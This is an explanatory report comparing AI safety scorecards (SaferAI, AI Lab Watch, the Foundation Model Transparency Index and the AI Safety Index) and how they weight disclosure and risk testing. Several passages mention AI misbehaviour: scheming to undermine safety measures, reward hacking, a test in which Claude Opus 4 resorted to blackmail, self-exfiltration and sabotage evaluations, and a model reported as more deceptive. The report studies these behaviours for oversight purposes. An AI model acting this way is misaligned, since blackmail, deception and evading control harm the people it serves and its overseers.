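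SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, and the figures in the paper are best read as a record of companies' 2025 frameworks. For Anthropic, the researchers graded the May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 replacement, which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

### Why Google DeepMind scored low

SaferAI's ratings score companies' safety frameworks and leave out their other safety publications, such as Google DeepMind's large body of research. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. For example, Anthropic described open-ended searches for harmful behavior in a 2022 paper, but Stelling's team could not tell whether the company still did them regularly. The team also thought that counting everything would favor large companies that publish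 more, and found system cards too uneven to score consistently.

Google DeepMind did well in places when judged on its framework alone. It was the only company to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI suggests: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that carries out AI research. It also tied its security measures to a published scale of security levels, which earned it 50% on a criterion where most companies scored zero.

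Governance was Google DeepMind's lowest-scoring dimension, at 11%. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils that oversaw its safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function" and made some of the danger thresholds vaguer. One threshold had referred to AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, and the new version dropped the multiple and the dates. These changes lowered the company's scores on individual criteria, but its total was 20% in both July 2025 and the later paper.

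Meta and Google DeepMind differ most on risk tolerance. Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and got 75% for describing its tolerance in words. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms and got 10%. Meta's list makes it easier for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments, but it does not show that Meta is better at preventing any of those outcomes.

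### How little disclosure counts

SaferAI has two groups of criteria on transparency, one under risk treatment and one under governance. Multiplying the published weights through the layers gives each criterion's share of the total:

| What the company commits to | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Sharing evaluation results with the public, governments and others | 1.06% |
| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | 0.19% |
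| Reporting publicly on its risks | 0.42% |
| Reporting publicly on its governance structure | 0.42% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 0.42% |
| **Both transparency groups together** | **2.5%** |

Having an internal audit function that covers AI counts for 2.5% of the total score, as much as everything in this table combined. A policy of pausing when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion of not interfering with outside evaluators' findings. This is among the paper's more worrying results for anyone who relies on those evaluators, but it barely affects the totals.

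A broader count of disclosure would bring the share to 6.5% by including a criterion worth 4%, which covers whether a company has risk models for all its risk areas and publishes them with dangerous details removed. But a risk model describes how harm could come about in general, so publishing one doesn't reveal what testers found when they examined a particular system.

SaferAI awards even these few points for promises. xAI got 75% for public reporting on its risks, despite Grok 4's missing model card. Google DeepMind got 25% because it listed the capabilities it tracks but didn't commit to publishing system cards or any other report of its risk assessments. That score doesn't depend on whether it publishes system cards.

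In another sense, the whole rating depends on disclosure, since a company that keeps its plans secret can't score any points. But SaferAI gives companies almost no credit for being open about their models. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on what a new model did in testing without changing its score. It could also raise its score by rewriting its framework, even if it published nothing about its models.

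### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI's main advantage over a panel of anonymous experts is that readers can trace how it reached a score. Someone who thinks Google DeepMind deserved more than 11% for governance can look up each criterion, read the passage the researchers relied on, and recalculate the total. The weights are a matter of opinion, but they are public and the same for every company.

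Even when a score can be traced, another grader might not reach the same one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp. Meta led Google DeepMind by about one point, and that lead would have more or less disappeared if the researchers had given Google DeepMind 50% instead of 25% for its risk models.

The paper contains some conflicting scores. In the discussion of the results, xAI gets 25% for naming people responsible for each risk, but in the full table of scores it gets 75%. This discrepancy is large enough to explain why xAI's governance score is 16% in one place and 19% in another. Anthropic's total also appears as both 34% and 35%. These conflicts don't change the broad picture, but they are a good reason to ignore differences of a point or two.

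The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a sheet from its July 2025 index, gave earlier scores using nearly the same criteria and weights as SaferAI. Meta scored 33% for risk identification on that sheet and 23% in SaferAI's later paper. The paper mentions new frameworks during the study only from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the difference probably isn't due to Meta rewriting its framework. The sheet divided some criteria more finely, which may account for part of the gap. The rest would have to come from graders interpreting much the same text differently.

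A more serious limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. A company could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach them. It could also promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues give both examples and say their method can't detect either problem.

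Promising more is also easier for some companies than others. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Smaller developers may have found good practices that the leaders should copy. But a company whose models are far from a danger threshold can also promise strict measures at that threshold without expecting to carry them out soon.

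A company that writes specific commitments to please SaferAI also gives regulators something to enforce under California's SB 53. The researchers regard this legal exposure as part of a framework's purpose. A high score is therefore some evidence that a company has accepted constraints, at least where such a law applies, but weak evidence that it is following them.

### Letter grades for the same documents

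Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a different way to grade these documents in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Experts would use their judgment to grade a framework from A to F on each of seven broad criteria, including robustness. The paper includes no grades for any company, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

Stelling and colleagues object that a company can't tell from a criterion such as robustness which practices would satisfy it. SaferAI's narrower criteria make the required practices clear, and the researchers expect a framework that scores well on these criteria to also score well under the broader rubric.

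That expectation is plausible but untested, and it might be wrong for a framework that defines its danger thresholds clearly but sets them too high. An expert asked about robustness could mark the company down for this, while SaferAI's checklist would miss it. However, experts might disagree about how high is too high, and a letter grade alone would not show the company what to change.

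## What did AI Lab Watch score, and what became of it?

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024, to track what AI companies were doing about extreme risks. He mostly tried to grade the companies' actions, which took more guesswork than SaferAI's scoring of written promises. He wrote at the time of the launch that the project was unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". In May 2025 he replaced the first scorecard with a new one written from scratch, and in September 2025 he stopped updating it.

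### From one action to a total

Stein-Perlman scored each company on each action in his list, using public information, and then combined the scores in two steps. A weighted average of the actions in a category gave the company's percentage for that category, and a weighted average of the seven categories gave its total. These were the scores on AI Lab Watch on July 13, 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
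|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
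| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Anthropic got 11.9 points of its total from risk assessment (27% of 44), 9.5 from safety research, 2.8 from sharing risk information, and 3.3 from the other four categories together.

A single action had little effect on a company's overall score. If one action made up a quarter of the category on sharing risk information, a company that went from no credit to full credit for it would gain 25 points in the category but only 2 points overall.

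Stein-Perlman weighted each item by its current importance for safety and by how much he could learn from a company's score on it. A very important action could therefore get a low weight if outsiders had no good way of knowing whether a company had taken it. He called both the weights and the scores for particular actions "largely judgment calls".

Risk assessment mostly meant testing models for dangerous capabilities. The next largest category covered scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. He wanted companies to be ready to catch a model scheming, especially while their own staff were using it. For security, he wanted companies to prepare to protect their model weights and code against the most capable hacking organizations in the world.

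Scheming, misuse and security made up 45% of the total score, and no company scored above 12% on any of them. A company that matched the best score in every category would have got about 29% overall, so Anthropic's 27% was close to the best existing practice but far below what Stein-Perlman thought companies should do.

### Credit for sharing risk information

Companies earned credit in this category for sharing information about incidents, risks and their models' capabilities. Stein-Perlman made an exception for some capabilities research, which he thought companies should keep private, presumably because it could help others build dangerous systems. The Stanford index encourages companies to reveal how they build their models, with no such exception.

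The category's weight of 8% is about three times what SaferAI gives to its two groups of transparency criteria, but it was still too small to change the order of the top three. Google DeepMind came second overall but scored only 13% in this category, compared with OpenAI's 32%. Matching Anthropic's 35% would have raised DeepMind's total by less than two points.

xAI's score of 28% is surprisingly high, only four points below OpenAI's. xAI got 1% for risk assessment, and Stein-Perlman reported in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a post from around the time of the relaunch, that the company ran no tests for dangerous capabilities. The 28% can therefore hardly have come from publishing the results of such tests. It presumably came from what xAI had said about incidents or about risks in general, but the category's description is too broad to tell which.

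This category supplied about three quarters of xAI's total. Without it, xAI would have scored below 1% and come last, behind DeepSeek. The 3% total alone did not show how xAI differed from Microsoft, which earned most of its points from safety research and none from sharing risk information.

### Why so many numbers?

Stein-Perlman admitted that he did not feel great about the numbers. In response, a reader asked in the comments under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "why are there so many of them on the website?" The reader thought the presentation put much more emphasis on scores than on information.

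Stein-Perlman replied that he knew of no better design, and no good way to make the numbers less prominent while keeping them useful. He added that they "convey a lot of real info" that a more cautious presentation would lose. Someone who had worked on the site's design also defended the numbers, arguing that without them visitors would face a huge amount of prose, whereas a table showed where companies differed most and which details were worth opening.

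Another reader liked the descriptions of each company but called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. A score of 37% meant that a company had earned 37% of the weighted credit available on Stein-Perlman's list, not that it had dealt with 37% of the danger. Since the list wasn't exhaustive, even a score of 100% would not have meant that a company was safe.

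The designer's defense seems right to me for large gaps, such as the gap between Anthropic's 44% and Meta's 1% for risk assessment, but it is much less convincing for the difference between 2% and 3%.

### Objections to the first version

Readers had made more specific complaints about the 2024 scorecard, including that it penalized companies for releasing their model weights. To meet its deployment criteria, a company had to keep its most powerful models private, offer them only through an API (which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers), or name a test result that would make it stop releasing weights. A critic replied that open release was not clearly harmful at the time, and that Meta did weigh the risks and benefits, since it had held back some image and video models because of deepfakes.

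Another commenter, who had advised Stein-Perlman on the project, agreed that this looked like a mistake, because a company that assessed the risks properly and then released the weights should have been fine. Stein-Perlman accepted that this part of the scorecard was flawed but doubted that clarifying such criteria would change any company's score. Mistral made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index two years later.

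The critic also thought that the scorecard focused on AI systems escaping human control, although it was presented as a guide to extreme risks in general. They thought it gave too many points for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break.

The complaint about security is harder to answer. The 2024 version rated Anthropic and OpenAI above older technology companies, which have spent many years protecting valuable data. Stein-Perlman said he shared the impression that Google's security was better, but he couldn't find objective criteria based on public information that would capture it. His security scores therefore partly measured what companies had disclosed about their security, although he was trying to grade their practices.

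One reader suggested a row for transparency that would include whether a company reported bad news about its safety research or only good news. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture was adequate, and said he wanted criteria that required as little personal judgment as possible. The rebuilt scorecard had a category for sharing risk information, but the category's short description doesn't distinguish between good news and bad.

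### Checking companies' test reports

Stein-Perlman launched a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis (AISafetyClaims.org), on the same day as the new scorecard. There he examined whether companies' reported tests supported their conclusions about safety. As far as he knew, almost nobody else was doing this. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives examples from each company, and the one about OpenAI's o3 model shows the method well.

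OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biology knowledge and ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was nearly saturated, meaning it could barely measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such help would have crossed the company's threshold for high risk, so the conclusion implied that o3 was still below it.

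OpenAI did not explain how it translated test results into an estimate of how much a novice would benefit, or say what result would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought the scores seemed to suggest that o3 did have dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

OpenAI could still have been right, because a model that answers written questions better than an expert may not be much use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An experiment comparing novices with and without the model would be better evidence. But OpenAI had given outsiders no way to check its conclusion, and a scorecard that only recorded whether the company had published its test results would not have shown this.

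Stein-Perlman's example from Anthropic was about how well the company's testers had drawn out their model's abilities. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 24% for this model and 21% for its predecessor. METR had previously got 51% with the predecessor. If the two sets of scores are comparable, better testing raised the score by 30 points, compared with 3 points from using the newer model.

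Anthropic said its figure and METR's were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman found this evasive, but he also said that METR reported its results in a complicated way and that he had not investigated it. The example gives good reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, but it does not show that the company had underestimated its model by that much.

Meta concluded from low scores on its own cybersecurity tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defenses against it. When other researchers let a model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of its tests, Meta listed the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation but used the same method again.

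In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* extended the argument to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three usually failed to explain why strong results indicated safety, and shared too little for outsiders to tell how badly the companies were underestimating their models.

Companies soon changed what they claimed. By August 2025, as Stein-Perlman described in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but argued that their safeguards would stop people from misusing the models. This moved the question from what a model could do to how well the safeguards worked. It doesn't prove that the earlier claims were false, since the models had improved in the meantime.

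Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were robust. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. xAI said that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were, and its model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. (He allowed that xAI might have deliberately kept its safeguards narrow.)

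He noted that Anthropic's security standard did not cover theft of model weights by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it was due to meet the standard. He thought most of the danger would come from future models, and that these details mattered mainly as evidence of whether companies were honest and on track.

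### Influence and closure

Stein-Perlman had hoped to attract public attention, but soon after the 2024 launch he said he had realized weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He went ahead with the launch largely to get feedback and decide whether to continue.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *Questions for labs* that he sent questions to several companies in 2024 and got one very limited reply, from someone writing in a personal capacity who answered none of the questions. He had waited only a week and said he wasn't trying to shame anyone. An Anthropic employee later sent corrections, including two pieces of information that were not yet public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. He had received no substantive corrections from any other company. As with the Future of Life Institute's survey, a company could improve its score by responding.

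In the autumn of 2025, The Information reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its new safety policy almost immediately by releasing a model called Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation through a close reading of company documents, and no news outlet had covered it before. The article brought the violation to a wider audience, but that isn't evidence that xAI changed anything. When Stein-Perlman criticized the policy itself in his newsletter, he noted that xAI had not replied.

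The newsletter ended that September. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists twenty issues of *AI Lab Watch*, the last on companies' policy advocacy. By October Stein-Perlman was writing about political donations. On his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he now says he researches donation opportunities and lists AI Lab Watch as past work, without giving a reason for the change.

He had said at the launch that he hoped to find an institution to house the project and planned to keep it up to date either way. Working alone, he was struggling to keep up even before he stopped. In August 2025 he warned that parts of the companion site did not yet cover GPT-5 or recent news about xAI.

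AI Lab Watch is of little use for tracking companies over time. Anthropic's 48 in 2024 and its 27% in 2025 come from different lists of actions, so the drop doesn't show whether Anthropic got worse. The rebuilt scorecard ran for only about four months. The site's record of companies' safety research, which the AI Safety Index drew on in 2026, is also likely to miss recent work if updates to it stopped when the rest of the site did.

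Another author could reuse AI Lab Watch's list of actions and published weights, but the scores depended on how Stein-Perlman judged each company. A stricter successor would lower the scores even if the companies had changed nothing. The Future of Life Institute has a milder version of this problem, since it can replace one reviewer while six others stay. To continue AI Lab Watch, a new author would probably have to rescore the old evidence before adding anything new.

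## What does the Foundation Model Transparency Index count?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company on whether it publishes each of 100 kinds of information about its flagship model and its practices. Each kind is worth one point, with no half points, so a company gets as much credit for revealing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. The score doesn't depend on whether the information reflects well on the company.

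Wan and colleagues sorted the 100 indicators of the December 2025 edition into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and what the company does about the consequences. This was the third edition and the first to change the indicators, with 55 new and nine unchanged.

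### How the team collects and scores information

Each indicator has a name, a question, notes on what earns the point, and an invented example of an answer that would earn it. In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports covering all 100 questions, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more using official company sources, and Stanford CRFM (2025), the university center behind the index, has put all thirteen online. Seven companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part and have no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

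A company that writes its own report has an advantage because it can include information that no outsider could have found, such as an organization chart. The seven companies that did so averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. This advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first group also averaged 4.6 points against 3.5 on six indicators where the evidence has to be public anyway, such as terms of use and open weights.

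For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also tried out an AI agent that searched company websites and read PDF files. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed something on eight. It also brought up material that looked relevant and wasn't, so researchers checked everything it found and decided all the scores themselves. (The agent ran on Claude 4, one of the models under review.)

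Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The team then showed each company its draft scores. Companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Anthropic took part at this stage, although it hadn't written a report.

### One point, from definition to award

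The indicator called "Risks evaluation" covers whether the developer tests its model for risks before release and publishes the results at release. To earn the point, a company must give precise numbers for most of the risks it listed under the previous indicator. The team's example gives five invented results from HarmBench, a public test of how often a model complies with harmful requests. Two of them are attack success rates of 12% for bioweapons design and 2% for misinformation.

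Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the evidence for Claude 4, nearly all of it from the model's system card. It covers how often Claude refused harmful requests, how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, and how it did on biology and hacking tests. It also covers reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test.

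The team awarded the point and explained in one sentence that Anthropic had evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed them at release. The notes contain no standard for how good the results must be, so a blackmail rate of 0% would have earned the same point.

Anthropic did less well on neighboring indicators. It named the outside organizations that tested Claude 4 before release, including the American and British government institutes for AI testing. It got no point, however, because it hadn't disclosed the terms, such as who controlled publication of the results. It also got no point for reproducibility, which requires a company to release the code and prompts for all its risk tests. Anthropic answered that some of its tests contain dangerous information and that published tests may end up in training data.

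That is a reasonable answer, and it makes the reproducibility indicator a poor guide to openness about severe risks. A company can publish everything if it tests only for biased or offensive answers, but it probably shouldn't if it tests whether its model can help make a bioweapon.

A company can also earn points by stating that it doesn't take a precaution. If it says it has no risk thresholds (levels of risk at which it would delay or change a release), it gets the same point as a company that describes its thresholds in detail. The same rule applies to seven other indicators, which cover outside testing, safeguards and protection against theft of the model. A company that did none of these things and said so would get all eight points, two more than Anthropic got.

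Giving points for such an admission makes sense in an index of disclosure, though it would be absurd in a safety ranking, because outsiders would learn something true and important from it. xAI, by contrast, disclosed too little to earn any points for risks or for the safeguards it builds into its model.

### Which indicators concern risk?

Thirty-one of the 100 indicators deal with risks, safeguards, evaluations, model behavior or incidents. One of them, on risk thresholds, belongs to a group about how companies release their models. The other thirty make up six groups:

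| Group | What companies get points for disclosing | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks (5) | Risks considered; test results; code and prompts for the tests; outside testing before release; parties hired to evaluate risks | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model mitigations (5) | Safeguards added in the later stages of training; which risk each addresses; test results with and without them; code and prompts for those tests; protection against theft of the model | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
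| Capabilities (4) | Abilities the company trained for; test results; code and prompts for the tests; overlap between training and test data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model behavior policy (4) | Permitted and prohibited behavior; desired style of response; system prompt; the model's intermediate reasoning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | Bug bounty; process for reporting flaws; legal protection for outside researchers; security incidents; misuse incidents; coordination with governments; user feedback | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
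| Downstream mitigations (5) | Safeguards in the company's own products, for outside developers and for business customers; detection of AI-generated content; guidance on responsible use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **All six groups (30)** | | **21** | **15** | **21** | **12** |
| **Training data and computing power (26)** | | **3** | **5** | **1** | **7** |

(The points follow from the percentages that Wan and colleagues give for each group. The last row omits three indicators on data processing, for which they don't break down the scores by company.)

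Together, these four developers got 58% of the available points on risk and related subjects, but only 15% on training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google said that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its approach. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators.

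The count of 31 is generous, because only 13 of those indicators directly cover what dangers a company looked for, what it did about them, or what went wrong. These are the ten on risks and model mitigations, the one on thresholds, and the two on incidents. Many of the others are easy for a large company to satisfy. All four developers in the table got at least four of the five points for downstream mitigations, which include advice to outside developers.

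Even the indicators on behavior and incidents mostly don't cover misbehavior by the model. The behavior indicators cover how the company wants its model to behave and whether users can read its intermediate reasoning. The definitions of the two incident indicators refer to security incidents and misuse. A company's tests for deception or blackmail can count toward the point for risk evaluation only if the company chose to list such behavior as a risk.

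### The December 2025 scores

The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 points, after averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Total score (of 100) | Points in the six risk-related groups (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 95 | 28 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Writer | 72 | 19 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 66 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 21 |
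| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | 41 | 15 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Amazon | 39 | 19 |
| OpenAI | o3 | OpenAI | 35 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 31 | 12 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 6 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 9 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Index team | 14 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 6 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average is correct only with 46 and 31.)

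IBM's score is the highest in the index's history, ten points above the previous record, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM got every upstream point. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the index team write that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to the data.

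The total scores are a poor guide to how open the large developers are about risk. Anthropic finished 11 points ahead of OpenAI, but the two tied in the six risk-related groups. Anthropic's lead came from other subjects, such as how people use its model, how researchers can get free access to it, and how it enforces its rules for users. Google finished six points ahead of OpenAI overall but six points behind it in the risk-related groups.

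Google got only one of the five points in the risks group, for listing the risks it considered. Late publication may be part of the reason. To earn the point for risk evaluation, a company must publish results when it releases the model, so even a thorough late report wouldn't count. Stanford HAI says Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments.

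### Leading without covering severe risks

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second without earning the point for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results. It disclosed much more than Anthropic about training data and computing power. That difference accounts for at least 15 of the 26 points separating the two companies. Writer did slightly worse than Anthropic on the risk-related groups. In principle, a company could miss all 31 risk-related indicators and still score 69, enough for third place.

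The index also lets each company draw up its own list of risks, which can include anything from factual unreliability to bioweapons. No indicator requires a dangerous-capability evaluation. A company that lists harassment, misinformation and leaks of personal data, and publishes a number for each, can earn the same point as one that has spent months testing whether its model could help someone start an epidemic.

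IBM got all five points for risks, while Anthropic got three, even though IBM's answer on risk evaluation had no separate category for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Wan and colleagues quote IBM's results on seven kinds of harm: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. The scores range from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, and are for Granite 3.0, an earlier version of the model under review.

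IBM put the cost of its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and a model that small is much less likely to be dangerous than the best models from Anthropic or OpenAI. IBM may have had less to report about severe risks, so it would be unfair to accuse it of hiding them. But the index doesn't adjust for what a model can do, so companies whose models pose the greatest risks don't have to disclose more about them to earn the same score.

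IBM and Writer also have commercial reasons to be open. Wan and colleagues note that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and may want to know about its training data, test results and safeguards before buying. Someone using a chatbot at home can do less with this information. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, but Amazon, which the team puts in the same category, scored only 39.

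### Many test results, little about method

Companies publish plenty of evaluations, but outsiders usually can't repeat them. This is how many of the thirteen companies earned each of the relevant points:

| What the company disclosed | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of what it trained for, considered or used | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
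| Code and prompts to reproduce the results | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Companies report more about their models' capabilities than about their risks, as one would expect when they have products to sell. Good results on coding or mathematics attract customers, but Wan and colleagues point out that publishing results on risks may increase a company's liability if someone later suffers harm. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for publishing risk results at release. Of these four, all but AI21 Labs also reported whether their safeguards worked.

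None of the thirteen companies reported train-test overlap, meaning how much of a test also appears in the model's training data. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model recalling answers it has already seen instead of working them out.

Missing details of method can matter just as much. Anthropic argued that it had used standard tests that anyone can find online. But for Tau-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, it had added instructions telling Claude to make better use of its reasoning. It didn't publish the exact setup, so the team withheld the point. Differences in setup may also explain why METR's RE-Bench score for an earlier Claude model was so much higher than Anthropic's.

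Companies also disclosed little about outside testing. Five named the parties they had hired to evaluate risks: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Judging by the scores for the risks group, only IBM and Writer earned the point for disclosing who had tested the model before release and on what terms. A company can also earn that point by stating that no outside party tested the model, so the point isn't proof of independent testing.

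The index is good at showing that code, prompts or terms are missing. It doesn't assess whether a company's test results support its conclusions, which is what Stein-Perlman asked about OpenAI's biology tests. A company that published alarming numbers and called its model safe would still get the point for risk evaluation if the numbers were precise and covered most of the risks on its list.

### Ties to the companies

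Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's four lead authors, started a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page. They say the team had finalized all scores before he started and he did no work on the project afterwards. Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

These steps don't rule out that Klyman was already considering the job while the team was scoring Google. But two people scored every indicator, the reports are public, and Google's score fell six points from the previous year, so there is little reason to suspect favoritism.

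Google and IBM also have partnerships with the Stanford institutes that house the index. The team says these partnerships did not affect the scores. IBM scored 95 because it worked hard on the questionnaire. Almost all its answers follow the format of the team's own examples.

Wan and colleagues expect their 2026 edition to find more openness about training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use, and the team matched its indicators to the official template. The researchers say the Act requires developers to disclose little else publicly. The average score could therefore rise in 2026 even if companies reveal nothing more about their models' risks.

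## Does reporting a model's misbehavior raise or lower a developer's grade?

On three of the four main scorecards, a developer does not appear to lose points for reporting that its model misbehaved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the same point for good and bad results, SaferAI grades only written promises, and AI Lab Watch gave credit for sharing information about incidents and risks. In the AI Safety Index, however, experts read what developers have reported and can lower their grades because of it. The experts' published comments on the July 2026 edition suggest that reporting misbehavior can either raise or lower a grade.

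### What reviewers have to weigh

The Future of Life Institute says its Risk Assessment domain judges how rigorously companies test their models, but the domain's grading scale also takes harm into account. An A calls for comprehensive tests, independent review and "no serious harm potential". A B is for serious harms that are "well-controlled", and an F is for harm that is "uncontrolled". A company that tests thoroughly and finds something alarming doesn't fit any of these descriptions, so each reviewer has to decide whether to grade the testing or the finding.

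Grades for Current Harms range from A (no meaningful safety failures) to F (widespread failures), but the domain's indicator on major incidents also covers whether the company disclosed the harm and took corrective action. Information Sharing has a separate indicator on reporting incidents. A company that admits an incident could therefore lower its grade in Current Harms and raise its grade in Information Sharing. The domains count equally, so a loss of 0.3 in one and a gain of 0.3 in the other would cancel out.

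### What each developer had reported

Almost all the evidence on deception and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) comes from the developers' own documents. The last column shows each company's Risk Assessment grades from the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, in that order.

| Company and model | What it tested | What it reported | Grade |
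|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Ability to act covertly; behavior in audits, training and internal use | Risk "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview | B, then C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Deception in typical ChatGPT use; misbehavior by coding agents; scheming and sabotage, tested by Apollo Research | "Slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, with no evidence of high severity | B, then C+ |
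| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stealth; awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested | Below the company's alert threshold; more aware than its predecessor, but inconsistently | C+ both times |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Misaligned tendencies; sabotage of AI research; copying itself out of the company's control | Risk of losing control "moderate or lower" | D, then D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Lying under pressure; sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | More deception and more manipulation | D, then D- |
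| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Nothing reported | Nothing | D+, then F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing reported | Nothing | D, then F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing reported | Nothing | D, then F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Nothing reported | Nothing | New entry, F |

xAI wasn't the only company to report a change for the worse. OpenAI and Anthropic did too, and the published comments don't criticize either of them for it. Both companies also explained how serious they thought the problem was, while xAI assigned no risk level to its results.

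### Alibaba Cloud's runaway agent

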